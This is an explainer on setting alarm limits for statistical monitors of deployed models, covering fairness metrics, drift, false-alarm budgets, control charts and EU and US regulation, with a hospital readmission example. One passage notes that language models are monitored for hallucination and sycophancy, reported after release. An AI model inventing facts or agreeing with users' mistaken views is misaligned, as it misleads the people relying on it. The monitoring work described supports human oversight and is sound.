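# Setting alarm limits for fairness and behaviour monitoring of deployed models

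## What a monitor watches and how its errors are measured

Sequential change detection is the branch of statistics concerned with detecting, while data are still coming in, that the process behind them has changed. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, trace it to industrial quality control in the 1920s and 1930s. A newer use is monitoring deployed models, meaning machine-learning models at work on real cases. For example, a hospital may use a model to predict which patients are about to have a dangerous drop in blood pressure, or a bank may use one to score loan applicants. A model that did well in testing can still get worse a year later, and its output will usually look the same as before.

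The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, held three workshops on this problem in 2025. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports on them. One basic question in the report is whether a system continues to work as intended, and the participants had no agreed way to answer it. One participant said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how."

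### The stream, the baseline and the change point

A monitor tracks a model's quality indirectly, through a stream of results in time order, such as errors, decisions or scores. Mathematically, these results are usually assumed to come from one probability distribution up to some unknown time, the change point, and from another afterwards. The baseline is both the acceptable behaviour before any change and the data used to estimate it. A monitor is a rule for deciding, from the results so far, whether to raise an alarm or wait for the next result. Most monitors reduce the stream to a single running number and raise the alarm when it reaches a set value, the alarm limit.

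The baseline includes some errors, even when a model works as promised. If a maker promises that a model's blood-pressure forecasts will be within 5 mmHg of the truth 95% of the time, one forecast in twenty will miss by more without anything being wrong. In *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022) borrow two terms from hospital quality control. Common-cause variation is the expected scatter, and special-cause variation is an unexpected change in the system. Their simulated example follows a blood-pressure model with one new patient per time step. At step 30, the patients' average blood pressure shifts a little, and the relation between the model's inputs and the outcome shifts a lot. The alarm comes at step 35, a delay of five patients. A lasting shift of this kind rarely shows in any single patient, so the monitor has to track a series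 of patients.

### The metrics

For example, a model might flag patients for extra care, with Y = 1 for a patient who needs the care and D = 1 for a patient the model flags. In this example, groups A and B each have 1,000 patients. In group A, 400 patients need the care, and the model flags 360 of them and 60 of the other 600. In group B, 200 patients need the care, and the model flags 160 of them and 80 of the other 800.

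| Metric | Definition | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | P(D ≠ Y) | 10% | 12% |
| Miss rate | P(D = 0, given Y = 1) | 10% | 20% |
| False-positive rate | P(D = 1, given Y = 0) | 10% | 10% |
| Selection rate | P(D = 1) | 42% | 24% |

The fairness metrics compare the two columns. The demographic-parity gap is the difference in selection rates, here 18 percentage points. The equal-opportunity gap is the difference in miss rates, here 10 points. Equalized odds requires both equal miss rates and equal false-positive rates, and a common single-number measure of it is the larger of the two differences, here also 10 points. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced equal opportunity and equalized odds, defining them in terms of the true-positive rate (one minus the miss rate).

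Selection rates can also be compared as a ratio. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) quotes the "four-fifths rule" of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, under which every group's selection rate must be at least 80% of the highest group's. In the example, the ratio is 24/42, or 57%.

The same change can improve one of these metrics and worsen another. A perfect model would flag exactly the patients who need care, 40% of group A and 20% of group B. Its equal-opportunity gap would be zero, but its demographic-parity gap would be 20 points, wider than before. An alarm on demographic parity can therefore go off because the model got better. Hardt and colleagues object more generally that demographic parity rules out the perfect predictor whenever need differs between groups, and that it allows a model to choose well in one group and carelessly in the other as long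 as the selection rates match. However, the selection rate is available as soon as the model decides, while miss rates can't be calculated until the true outcome is known.

Many models output a probability as a score and flag the case if the score exceeds a cut-off. The scores are calibrated if they match observed frequencies, so that about 20% of the cases that score 0.2 turn out positive. Hardt and colleagues point out that good calibration within each group does not generally ensure equalized odds, so monitoring one does not replace monitoring the other. The AUC, another metric for scores, is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Feng and colleagues note that a monitor can chart an average of individual losses, such as the error rate, one case at a time, but needs a batch of cases to compute the AUC.

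For a language model there may be no true outcome, so the metrics describe behaviour instead. The refusal rate is the share of requests that the model declines. Other metrics include answer length, the share of answers that contain an invented fact, and the share that agree with the user's mistaken opinion. Rao and colleagues list the last two problems, hallucination and sycophancy, among those reported after release. Once someone has decided how to score an answer, the scores can be monitored like any other stream of data.

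### What can change

Input drift is a change in the cases that reach the model, for example when a hospital starts to admit older patients. The relation between inputs and outcomes can also change, so that the same patient now has different prospects. Feng and colleagues give the example of a hospital that adopts new guidelines for treating low blood pressure, after which a patient's medication history no longer predicts the same future pressure. Finally, the model itself can change even if nothing else has, because a vendor released a new version or somebody moved the cut-off. Workshop participants told Rao and colleagues that they struggled to keep up with vendors' rapid releases.

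"Data drift" usually means input drift, and "concept drift" means a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, but Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of Data Drift and Outliers Affecting Machine Learning Model Performance Over Time*, remark that the literature uses the terms inconsistently. "Covariate shift" is input drift with that relation unchanged. "Label shift" means that positives become more or less common while positive cases look the same as before. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, doubt that real changes fit these categories. For example, flu becomes more common in a flu season, and a mutation may alter its symptoms at the same time. They also show that a large shift can be harmless to a model that separates the classes well.

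A rising error rate does not show which of these has happened, but some easy checks help. One is to run a fixed set of inputs through the model every day. Any change in the outputs must then come from a change in the model or its settings, or from randomness in the model's output.

### False alarms and delay

Suppose nothing ever changes, so every alarm is false. The average run length (ARL) is then the expected time to the first alarm, and the false-alarm probability is the chance that an alarm ever comes, however long the monitor runs.

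These sound like two ways to say the same thing, and they aren't. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, set out the relation. If the false-alarm probability is 5%, then 95% of the time the monitor runs forever, and the average over all runs is infinite. If the ARL is finite, however large, a false alarm is certain to come eventually. They recommend the false-alarm probability where a false alarm is unacceptably costly and the ARL where people can put up with one now and then. (Some authors use "probability of false alarm" for the chance of an alarm before the change. That requires a probability distribution for the change point, and without one, as *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) observes, the quantity is not well defined.)

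The ARL is an average, so it can hide a high chance of early false alarms. A monitor that raises a false alarm on day 1 half the time and on day 1,999 the other half has an ARL of 1,000 days. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) calls such alarms "front-loaded" and adds a second requirement to rule them out. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove a form of this requirement for their own monitors, in which the chance of a false alarm within the first m observations is at most m divided by the chosen ARL. With an ARL of 1,000 days, the chance of a false alarm in the first 30 days is at most 3%.

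Detection delay is the time from the change point to the alarm. The average delay depends on when the change occurs and on the results before it. A common measure, proposed by the statistician Moshe Pollak, is the longest average delay across all possible change points, counting only cases with no false alarm before the change. Gary Lorden's stricter measure also assumes the least favourable sequence of results before the change.

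Halme and Koivunen compared how quickly four procedures, all set to an ARL of 1,000, detected a shift of half a standard deviation in the mean. All four were slowest when the change came at the first observation, because the running number is then farthest from the alarm limit. CUSUM, a chart that accumulates evidence of a change and restarts at zero when the total turns negative, had the shortest worst-case delay. Other procedures were quicker for later change points, so no single procedure was best even at the same ARL.

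If the ARL is free to vary, the conflict is plain. A monitor that raises an alarm at every observation has no delay, and one that never raises an alarm makes no false ones. Everything useful lies in between, and moving the alarm limit improves one error at the expense of the other. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, illustrate this with a simulated stream whose mean rises by a tenth of a standard deviation at observation 500. With an alarm limit of 2, CUSUM detects the change after 60 observations. With a limit of 1 it would react faster, except that it has already raised a false alarm at observation 112. (This is one simulated stream, so the 60 is a single draw and no guide to the average.)

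Theory puts a floor under the delay. For a large ARL, no monitor can have a worst-case average delay much below

log(ARL) / I,

where log is the natural logarithm and I is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average evidence that one observation from after the change provides against the baseline. Suppose a model's error rate goes from 10% to 15%. Then

I = 0.15 × log(0.15/0.10) + 0.85 × log(0.85/0.90) ≈ 0.0122.

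With an ARL of 10,000 decisions the floor is about 750 decisions, and with an ARL of 100,000 it is about 940, so cutting false alarms tenfold adds only about 190 decisions of delay. The size of the change affects the delay far more. If the error rate doubles to 20%, I is about 0.044 and the floor for an ARL of 10,000 drops to roughly 210 decisions. These figures are approximations for long run lengths, and they assume that the monitor's designer knows both distributions exactly, so a real monitor will do worse.

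In the experiments of *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization* (2025), monitors with a cap on the false-alarm probability had significantly longer average delays than monitors with a chosen ARL. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, prove that under mild conditions the average delay of a capped monitor is infinite when the baseline is unknown. This is because the behaviour after the change could also have been an acceptable baseline, and the monitor would probably stay silent forever on a stream that had always behaved that way. It therefore has some chance of staying silent forever after a real change, and even a tiny chance makes the average delay infinite. Delay guarantees for such monitors instead give a time by which the monitor will detect the change with high probability.

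### Why a daily significance test goes wrong

Many teams monitor a model by running a significance test on each day's data and raising an alarm when the p-value falls below 5%. The 5% is the chance of a false alarm from one test. When the test is repeated every day, it gives a false alarm every 20 days on average, an ARL that the team never deliberately chose. The chance of at least one false alarm in a 30-day month is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. If the team tracks six metrics in each of six groups and the 36 tests are independent, they produce an average of 36 × 0.05 = 1.8 false alarms a day, and most days have at least one.

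Repeated tests on overlapping data raise the chance of a false alarm less than independent tests do, but still substantially. Ackerman and colleagues simulated 100 observations with a true mean of zero. After each one from the 20th to the 100th, they tested at the 5% level whether the mean so far differed from zero. At least one of these 81 tests gave a false alarm in about 23% of 10,000 simulations, compared with the 98.4% expected if the tests were independent.

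Pooling all the data since launch and checking a confidence bound instead does not solve the problem. Podkopaev and Ramdas drew streams of zeros and ones with a true mean of 0.6 and computed the standard textbook lower bound for the mean, which should exceed the true value at most 10% of the time. When they checked the bound once per stream, at a sample size fixed in advance, its error rate stayed within that limit. When they recomputed it as the data came in, over 1,000 streams of up to 1,000 observations, the share of streams in which it had exceeded 0.6 at least once quickly passed 10% and kept growing. This happens because the distance between the sample mean and the true mean, measured in standard errors, has no upper limit as data accumulate, so a bound that is checked indefinitely will eventually exceed the true mean.

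One repair is to divide the 10% among the successive looks, giving each later look a smaller share. Podkopaev and Ramdas tried this too, but the bounds were needlessly wide because the correction doesn't account for how much successive looks have in common. They compared these bounds with one from earlier work by Ian Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, meant to hold however often one looks. Its error rate stayed within 10% under both regimes, and it was tighter than the corrected bound at every sample size they compared.

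### Five drift detectors on data that did not change

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, tested five popular drift detectors on 30 simulated days of data with no drift. The data came from Adult Income, a standard dataset of about 30,000 people with 14 features. Each day's batch was a random sample from the reference data, so every alarm was false. Singh repeated each run with five random seeds and varied the batch size from 50 to 500.

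The population stability index (PSI), which is common in credit scoring, had the worst result. It sorts a feature's values into bins (ten here), finds the share of the reference data (p) and of the new batch (q) in each bin, and adds up (q − p) × log(q/p) over all bins. By industry custom, a value of 0.2 raises an alarm.

| Batch size | PSI: days with a false alarm, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| 50 | 30.0 |
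| 100 | 29.0 |
| 150 | 12.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 |
| 250 | 0.4 |

This part of the study is convincing, and a rough calculation shows that much of the result comes from batch size. With ten bins, a large reference set and no change in the data, the index averages about 9 divided by the batch size. That is 0.045 for a batch of 200 but 0.18 for a batch of 50, which is almost at the customary alarm limit of 0.2. Because the limit is not adjusted for sample size, its false-alarm rate varies with the number of cases that day.

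The other detectors' results deserve more caution. Three of these detectors are significance tests at the 5% level: the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares a feature's distribution in the two samples, and MMD and LSDD, which measure the distance between whole samples. A valid 5% test should raise an alarm on about 1.5 of 30 unchanged days, and on far more if any one of 14 features can trigger it. These three averaged between 0 and 0.6 alarm days. With batches of 100, MMD raised no alarm in 150 simulated days, and the chance of that with a valid test on independent days is about 1 in 2,000. MMD also missed every shift that Singh injected into the age feature, including one of 20 years. The low counts therefore seem more likely to reflect insensitive tests than good control of false alarms.

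Singh also reports on a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. The paper gives the corrected level as about 0.007 for 14 features, but 0.05/14 is 0.0036, and 0.007 would fit seven features. According to the abstract, the correction reduces false alarms, but in the detailed results the corrected and uncorrected counts are identical for all three tests at every batch size. Because of these discrepancies, the study gives no usable evidence of the correction's effect.

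## Choosing the metric, the smallest change that matters and the false-alarm budget

The PSI limit of 0.2 is an industry custom that doesn't depend on what a model is for or how serious its mistakes are. Before doing any statistics, a team has to decide which metric to watch, how much worsening it will accept, how small a change is worth catching and how many false alarms its staff can handle.

### Choosing the metric from the harm

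In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) compare three kinds of hospital model by who reads the score, what they do next and what happens to the patient when the model is wrong.

In the last days before discharge, a readmission model predicts whether a patient will soon be back in hospital. Discharge planners give high-scoring patients earlier follow-up appointments, nursing visits at home and help with medication. A false positive uses some of the limited capacity for these services. After a miss, a high-risk patient goes home without support, which can lead to an avoidable readmission or death. Roy and colleagues therefore prioritise the miss rate and compare it between groups. Unstable housing and lack of transport raise the risk of readmission and are more common in groups that already get less care, so a high miss rate in such a group means that the people the support was meant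 for don't get it.

A sepsis model sends alerts to nurses and doctors throughout a patient's stay. Misses matter most here too. Roy and colleagues cite a study of septic shock in which survival fell by about 7.6% for each hour's delay in effective treatment. But staff who get too many false alerts start to ignore the real ones. Since a model can lower its miss rate just by sending more alerts, Roy and colleagues compare miss rates at a fixed alert rate. A monitor therefore needs to chart both the miss rate and the alert rate, because a fall in the first is hard to interpret without the second.

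Intensive-care doctors, by contrast, read a mortality model's score as a probability, which informs decisions about treatment and conversations with families about the end of life. If the model gives a 60% risk of death to patients in one group whose true risk is 40%, it may still rank them correctly and have a good AUC within the group, but their families will be told the wrong risk. The metric should therefore be calibration within each group. The expected calibration error is the average absolute difference between the mean score and the observed death rate across bins of scores, weighted by the number of patients in each bin. The maximum calibration error is the largest of these differences.

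Roy and colleagues recommend reporting both the expected and the maximum calibration error, because in their simulations of 16 diseases the maximum averaged 0.34, about five times the expected error. But the maximum is a poor metric to chart. Their median subgroup had 308 patients, or about 30 in each of ten bins. An outcome rate of 30% estimated from 30 patients is typically off by 8 percentage points by chance, so the largest of ten such errors will look alarming even if the model is perfectly calibrated.

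These choices of metric depend on reasoning about harm, and no experiment could settle them. But the simulations show that the wrong metric can hide a problem. When Roy and colleagues recalibrated each group's scores, calibration improved in 33 of 48 runs, but the equalized-odds gap widened in 28. So in at least 13 runs, a team that tracked only calibration would have seen an improvement while the gap in error rates grew.

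The outcome needs the same scrutiny as the metric. Roy and colleagues describe a widely used US algorithm that predicted health costs as a stand-in for health needs. Black patients had lower costs than equally ill White patients, so the algorithm gave them lower scores. A monitor comparing predicted costs with actual costs would not have detected this problem.

### The running example

The numbers from here on come from an invented readmission model that scores 1,000 discharges a day. Of these patients, 15% return to hospital within 30 days. At baseline the model misses 20% of the readmitted patients, or 30 of 150 a day. After the change point it misses 30%, or 45 a day, so 15 more patients a day go home without the follow-up they needed. The true outcomes are known only after 30 days. The hospital can tolerate one false alarm in two years.

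One group makes up 5% of the patients, or 50 discharges a day. If its readmission rate is also 15%, it has 7.5 readmissions a day. Only readmitted patients count towards a miss rate, so this group provides very little data each day. Roy and colleagues make the same point about equalized odds, where the number of positive cases in the smaller group determines the effective sample size. If the model gets worse for this group alone, the overall miss rate rises only from 20% to 20.5%.

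### Harmful change and the tolerance

With enough data, almost any difference becomes statistically significant. Suppose the average age of the hospital's patients rises by 0.4 years, and individual ages have a standard deviation of 15 years. Comparing two months with 30,000 discharges each would typically give a p-value of about 0.001, but such a small change would not be a reason to retrain a model. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) cites a study of deployed supply-chain models in which every Kolmogorov–Smirnov test was highly significant and none of the differences mattered in practice.

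Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that a monitor should ignore harmless shifts and raise an alarm only when a chosen measure of loss, such as the error rate, has risen by more than a tolerance. They give three ways to set it:

- **Absolute:** the new rate exceeds the baseline plus a margin, for example five percentage points.
- **Relative:** the new rate exceeds the baseline by a given proportion, for example a quarter.
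- **Fixed:** performance crosses a set level whatever the baseline was, for example accuracy below 80%.

For a baseline miss rate of 20%, a margin of five percentage points and a relative margin of one quarter both allow 25%. The two limits differ when the baseline is low. For a baseline false-positive rate of 2%, the relative margin allows 2.5%, while the five-point margin allows 7%, over three times the original rate. A relative margin usually makes more sense for rare errors.

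A relative tolerance can work badly for fairness. If group A has a miss rate of 10% and group B has one of 20%, a relative tolerance of one quarter lets the rates rise to 12.5% and 25% without an alarm. The miss rate can rise by twice as many percentage points for group B, which was already worse off, and the gap can widen from 10 to 12.5 points. A team that cares about the gap should set a tolerance on the gap itself, which needs its own tests.

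Absolute and relative tolerances also preserve any fault in the baseline. A model that always missed 40% of one group's cases can go on doing so without an alarm. If a team re-estimates the baseline every year with a five-point tolerance, a miss rate of 20% can reach 35% in three years, also without an alarm. A fixed level prevents both problems if someone is willing to say what level is acceptable.

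Uncertainty about the baseline increases the effective tolerance. Podkopaev and Ramdas compare new data with an upper confidence bound on the baseline rate, so that an underestimated baseline does not cause false alarms. Suppose the hospital estimated its miss rate from 1,000 readmitted patients. Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any distribution of losses between 0 and 1, then puts the 97.5% upper limit 4.3 points above the estimate, so a five-point tolerance is effectively 9.3 points. With 10,000 patients, the extra margin shrinks to 1.4 points, and the variance-adaptive bounds that Podkopaev and Ramdas prefer can reduce it further.

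Podkopaev and Ramdas allow for gradual drift by applying the tolerance to the average loss since monitoring began, but this also makes a long-running monitor slow to detect a change. If the miss rate is 20% for 100 days and then jumps to 30%, the average needs another 100 days to reach 25%. CUSUM avoids this delay because it restarts at zero, which keeps a long good spell from offsetting a later increase.

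Input drift is still worth monitoring. Feng and colleagues point out that charts of the inputs work even when outcomes arrive late or are hard to measure. An alarm on the inputs is a reason to look at the data, but on its own it is weak evidence that patients are being harmed.

### The smallest change worth detecting

The tolerance is the largest worsening the team will accept. The smallest change worth detecting is the smallest one the team wants to catch quickly, and it must be larger than the tolerance. To find it, the team can ask what the hospital would do if it knew the new miss rate for certain. If the hospital would carry on as before, the change is too small to design for.

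The table shows the worst-case average delay in detecting each size of change in the running example. The delays come from a standard approximation for CUSUM, with the chart tuned to each change and an ARL of two years. They include the 30-day wait for outcomes.

| New miss rate | Extra misses a day | Readmitted patients needed | Days to alarm | Extra misses by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | 3 | 3,200 | 51 | 150 |
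| 25% | 7.5 | 770 | 35 | 260 |
| 30% | 15 | 250 | 32 | 470 |

(The simpler formula log(ARL)/I is accurate only for extremely long run lengths, and it is not a true floor at realistic ones. It gives 410 patients in the last row instead of 250. For an error rate that goes from 10% to 15%, with an ARL of 10,000, it gives 750 decisions where CUSUM needs about 310.)

Halving the size of the change roughly triples the number of patients needed to detect it. But the rise to 30% takes less than two days of outcomes to detect. Nearly all of the delay comes from waiting for those outcomes, so a better statistical method would barely shorten the delay for large changes in a busy hospital.

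A separate chart for the small group, also with an ARL of two years, would need about 140 of the group's readmitted patients to detect a rise in its miss rate from 20% to 30%. That takes 19 days of outcomes after the 30-day wait. A chart of the overall miss rate would need about 134 days of outcomes to detect the same change, even if the team tuned it to a rise of half a percentage point.

A tolerance lengthens the delay too. Suppose the hospital wants no more than one false alarm in two years for any miss rate up to 25%, and still wants to detect 30%. The chart must then distinguish 30% from 25% instead of from 20%, which takes about 860 readmitted patients, three and a half times as many as before. The whole hospital produces that many outcomes in less than six days, so the tolerance is practical there, but detection in the small group would take much longer.

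### From staff time to a false-alarm budget

According to Feng and colleagues, a well-designed chart keeps the false-alarm rate below a preset level and, within that constraint, minimises the delay in detecting a change. They don't specify the level. A natural way to set it is by the staff time an investigation takes. They say responding to an alarm involves the model's developer, healthcare staff, IT professionals and statisticians. If an investigation takes four people three days, or 12 person-days, and the hospital is willing to spend six person-days a year on false alarms, it can accept one false alarm every two years.

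The software will probably want this figure as a number of observations, and the right number depends on what the chart counts.

| What the chart counts | Per day | ARL for one false alarm in two years |
|---|---|---|
| Daily summaries | 1 | 730 |
| Discharges (for the selection rate) | 1,000 | 730,000 |
| Readmitted patients (for the miss rate) | 150 | 109,500 |
| Readmitted patients in the small group | 7.5 | 5,475 |

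An ARL copied from the literature can easily be unsuitable. For example, the ARL of 1,000 that Halme and Koivunen used in their comparison would give the hospital's miss-rate chart a false alarm about once a week.

The budget covers all the charts together. If the hospital runs one chart for all patients and one for the small group, each with an ARL of two years, it should expect one false alarm a year on average. Even a single chart with an ARL of two years can raise a false alarm sooner than that. If a false alarm is equally likely at any time, the chance of at least one on that chart is 39% in the first year and 63% in the first two.

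The false-alarm budget has to account for whether people will believe the alarms, as well as for staff time. Whether they believe them depends on how often the model fails. With one false alarm every two years, and one harmful change a year that the monitor catches, two alarms in three are real. If harmful changes come once in ten years, only one alarm in six is real, and staff may reasonably start to doubt the monitor.

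If the hospital allowed one false alarm every two months, twelve times its budget, the chart for all patients would detect the rise to 30% only about 0.6 days sooner, which isn't worth the extra false alarms. For the small group, the same change would speed up detection by about ten days, which might be worth it. So there is a case for giving most of the false-alarm budget to the charts with the least data.

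Roy and colleagues saw a similar trade-off when they tried three alarm limits on a CUSUM chart of the equalized-odds gap. Each observation summarised 1,200 simulated patients, and there were 48 runs. Between the loosest limit and the strictest, the estimated ARL rose from 10 observations to 52. The number of changes detected fell from 41 to 38, and the average delay for those detected rose from about 1,800 patients to 3,400. At 1,000 patients a day, an ARL of 52 observations is about two months, so even the strictest limit would exceed the example's budget about twelvefold. (The 11 false alarms at that limit came from only 3 of the runs, so they would probably have led to fewer than 11 separate investigations.)

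Roy and colleagues decline to recommend a default limit. They think a hospital has to fix a target ARL in advance, weighing the harm of a late alarm against the work of reviewing a false one, and then calibrate the limit on stable data from its own patients. If a hospital can assign a monetary cost to both, a formula gives the limit with the lowest cost, but assigning a cost to a missed patient is as much a moral judgement as a financial one.

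A vendor that monitors its own product has a reason to prefer a high alarm limit and a wide tolerance, so it matters who sets them. Feng and colleagues expect vendors to help design the monitoring but want an independent body to carry it out.

### What law and regulators supply

As of December 2026, EU rules require post-market monitoring, the US regulator is asking how to monitor medical AI, and the four-fifths rule gives a level for one metric. None of them sets a false-alarm rate or a maximum detection delay, so those choices are left to the people who run the monitor.

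In the EU, *Article 72* of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to set up post-market monitoring in proportion to the technology and its risks. They must actively and systematically collect, document and analyse data on how the system performs. The original Act gave the European Commission the power to impose a template for the monitoring plan, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, removed it. The Commission must instead publish guidance, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. The stated aim is to let providers fit the monitoring to their own organisation, so an EU-wide alarm limit looks unlikely.

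The amendment postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 72 is outside the postponed chapter, so the legal tracker Digital Policy Alert lists it as applying to many regulated products since 2 August 2026 (*Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, 2026). But the rules that define a high-risk system were also postponed, so it is unclear how much a provider has to do before those rules apply.

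Technical standards could eventually supply numbers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, has appeared and that the others are still in development.

The amendment does help with data for fairness monitoring. A new Article 4a lets providers of AI systems and organisations that use them process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be adequate. They must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. A team that wants to compare next year's miss rates with this year's should therefore decide early which group-level counts to keep.

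The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is still gathering views, and none of the steps described here imposes alarm limits. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and invited comments on topics including monitoring after release. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that it received hundreds. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI is among the agency's priorities for new guidance in fiscal year 2027. *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the agency has authorised over 1,600 AI devices and has no central means of tracking how they perform in use, a gap that a new contract is meant to close.

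Solozobov notes that US regulators, in their model risk guidance SR 11-7, expect banks to compare a model's outputs with actual outcomes. Neither that guidance nor the AI Act specifies how to monitor a model while the outcomes are still unknown.

The number in the four-fifths rule is a tolerance. The rule comes from the 1978 US federal guidelines on hiring, which treat a breach as a sign of possible discrimination and allow exceptions when samples are small. It has been unclear how much the rule matters in federal enforcement since April 2025, when an executive order required agencies to give low priority to cases about unequal outcomes without proof of intent.

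Even where the rule applies, it makes a poor alarm limit because its 80% threshold, like the customary PSI limit, is the same for every sample size. Suppose the readmission model flags 25% of patients in every group, so there is no disparity. With 50 discharges a day, the small group's selection rate would still fall below four-fifths of the other patients' rate on about one day in five by chance. Over a month's 1,500 discharges, this would almost never happen.

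## Control charts with a known baseline, and how to set their alarm limits

Unlike the four-fifths rule, control charts account for chance variation in a metric. The four classical charts are decades old and need very little computing. Their theory assumes that the team knows the baseline distribution exactly and that the observations are independent. Neither assumption holds exactly for a deployed model, and small departures can change the false-alarm rate a great deal.

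### The four charts

Walter Shewhart's chart, from the 1920s, raises an alarm when the latest observation is more than three standard deviations from the baseline mean. For normally distributed values, this happens by chance with probability 0.27%, so the ARL is 1/0.0027, or about 370 observations. The chart ignores earlier observations, so after a shift of one standard deviation, each new value has only a 2.3% chance of crossing the limit, even if many slightly high values came before it. Feng and colleagues suggest using it for isolated errors rather than lasting shifts.

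The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) has a fading memory. It starts at the baseline mean, and each new value x moves it a little:

z(n) = λ × x(n) + (1 − λ) × z(n−1).

With λ = 0.2, the latest value has a weight of 20%, the one before it 16%, then 12.8%, and so on. The alarm limit is a chosen multiple of the standard deviation of z. A large λ makes the chart behave like Shewhart's, and a small one makes it better at detecting small shifts.

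CUSUM, which E. S. Page proposed in 1954, adds up deviations from the baseline. Let y be the latest value's distance above the baseline mean, in standard deviations. Then

C(n) = max(0, C(n−1) + y(n) − k),

and the alarm comes when C reaches the limit h. The allowance k is usually half the shift that the team wants to detect, so that C tends to fall before the change and to rise after it.

*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, works through 15 simulated measurements with a standard deviation of 5. The mean is 50 for the first seven and about 56.6 for the rest. No measurement crosses the three-sigma limits. A CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5 is at 0.14 after the seventh measurement. The next five measurements are 1.95, 1.89, 1.86, 1.14 and 1.43 standard deviations above 50, which raises the total to 1.59, 2.99, 4.35, 4.98 and 5.91, so the alarm comes five measurements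 after the change. An EWMA with λ = 0.2 and the same ARL raises its alarm two measurements sooner, but the two charts are about equally fast on average for a shift of this size, so the difference here is due to chance. The last time the CUSUM total was zero is a natural but rough estimate of the change point. In this example it was after the first measurement, which is six measurements too early.

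The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure works with likelihood ratios. An observation's likelihood ratio, L, is its probability after the change divided by its probability under the baseline. In the running example the miss rate goes from 20% to 30%, so L is 0.30/0.20 = 1.5 for a patient the model missed and 0.70/0.80 = 0.875 for one it flagged. The running number starts at zero and follows

R(n) = (1 + R(n−1)) × L(n).

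After one missed patient R is 1.5, and after a flagged one it is 2.5 × 0.875 = 2.19.

CUSUM also has a likelihood form, W(n) = max(0, W(n−1) + log L(n)). For normal data and a shift of one standard deviation, log L is y − ½, so this is the same chart as before with k = ½. Wang and Xie (2022) explain in *Sequential change-point detection* that CUSUM uses the change point that fits the data best, while Shiryaev–Roberts adds up the evidence for every possible change point.

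The Shiryaev–Roberts limit is the easiest of the four to set. Under the baseline, R grows on average by exactly one per observation, so a limit of A gives an ARL of at least A, and usually only slightly more. *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009) gives a limit of 943 for an ARL of 1,000 and a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation.

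### How fast they are

The next table gives the average number of observations before an alarm for normal data. The figures for the CUSUM with a limit of 4 come from the software company SAS, and the rest come from the textbook chapter. All the charts are two-sided, so they detect decreases as well as increases, and both CUSUMs have k = 0.5.

| Shift, in standard deviations | Three-sigma chart | EWMA, λ = 0.2 | CUSUM, limit 4 | CUSUM, limit 5 |
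|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the ARL) | 370 | 465 | 168 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 40 | 27 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 | 8.4 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 2.6 |

CUSUM with a limit of 5 detects a shift of one standard deviation four times as fast as the three-sigma chart and has fewer false alarms. The three-sigma chart is faster only for very large shifts, and then only slightly. Some teams run both.

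The limit of 4 is a common default. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2024) used it with k = 0.5 on daily batches of medical images. With these settings, normal data triggers a false alarm about every 168 days, which may not suit the people who have to investigate.

Two adjustments have little downside. If only increases matter, as with a miss rate, the team can drop the half of the chart that detects decreases, which doubles the ARL (from 168 to 335 with a limit of 4). After a repair or model update, when there is a real chance that something is still wrong, the team can start the chart at h/2 instead of zero. With a limit of 5, this head start shortens the delay in detecting a one-standard-deviation shift from 10.4 observations to 6.4, while the ARL falls only from 465 to 430.

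### Why a stricter limit costs so little delay

A log-likelihood CUSUM with limit h has an average run length (ARL) of at least e^h observations before a false alarm. It detects a real change after a delay of about h/I observations, where I is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average evidence per observation after the change.

Wang and Xie prove the ARL bound by splitting the chart's path into attempts. An attempt starts with the total at zero and ends when the total either reaches h or falls below zero. Under the baseline, the likelihood ratio of the data in an attempt starts at one, and its expected value stays there. Because the ratio can't be negative, its chance of ever reaching e^h is at most e^−h. A higher chance would push the expected value above one. The chart therefore needs at least e^h attempts on average to produce a false alarm, and every attempt takes at least one observation.

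After the change, each observation adds I to the total on average, so the total takes about h/I observations to rise from zero to h. Setting h = log(ARL) guarantees the ARL and gives a delay of about log(ARL)/I, which matches the theoretical minimum.

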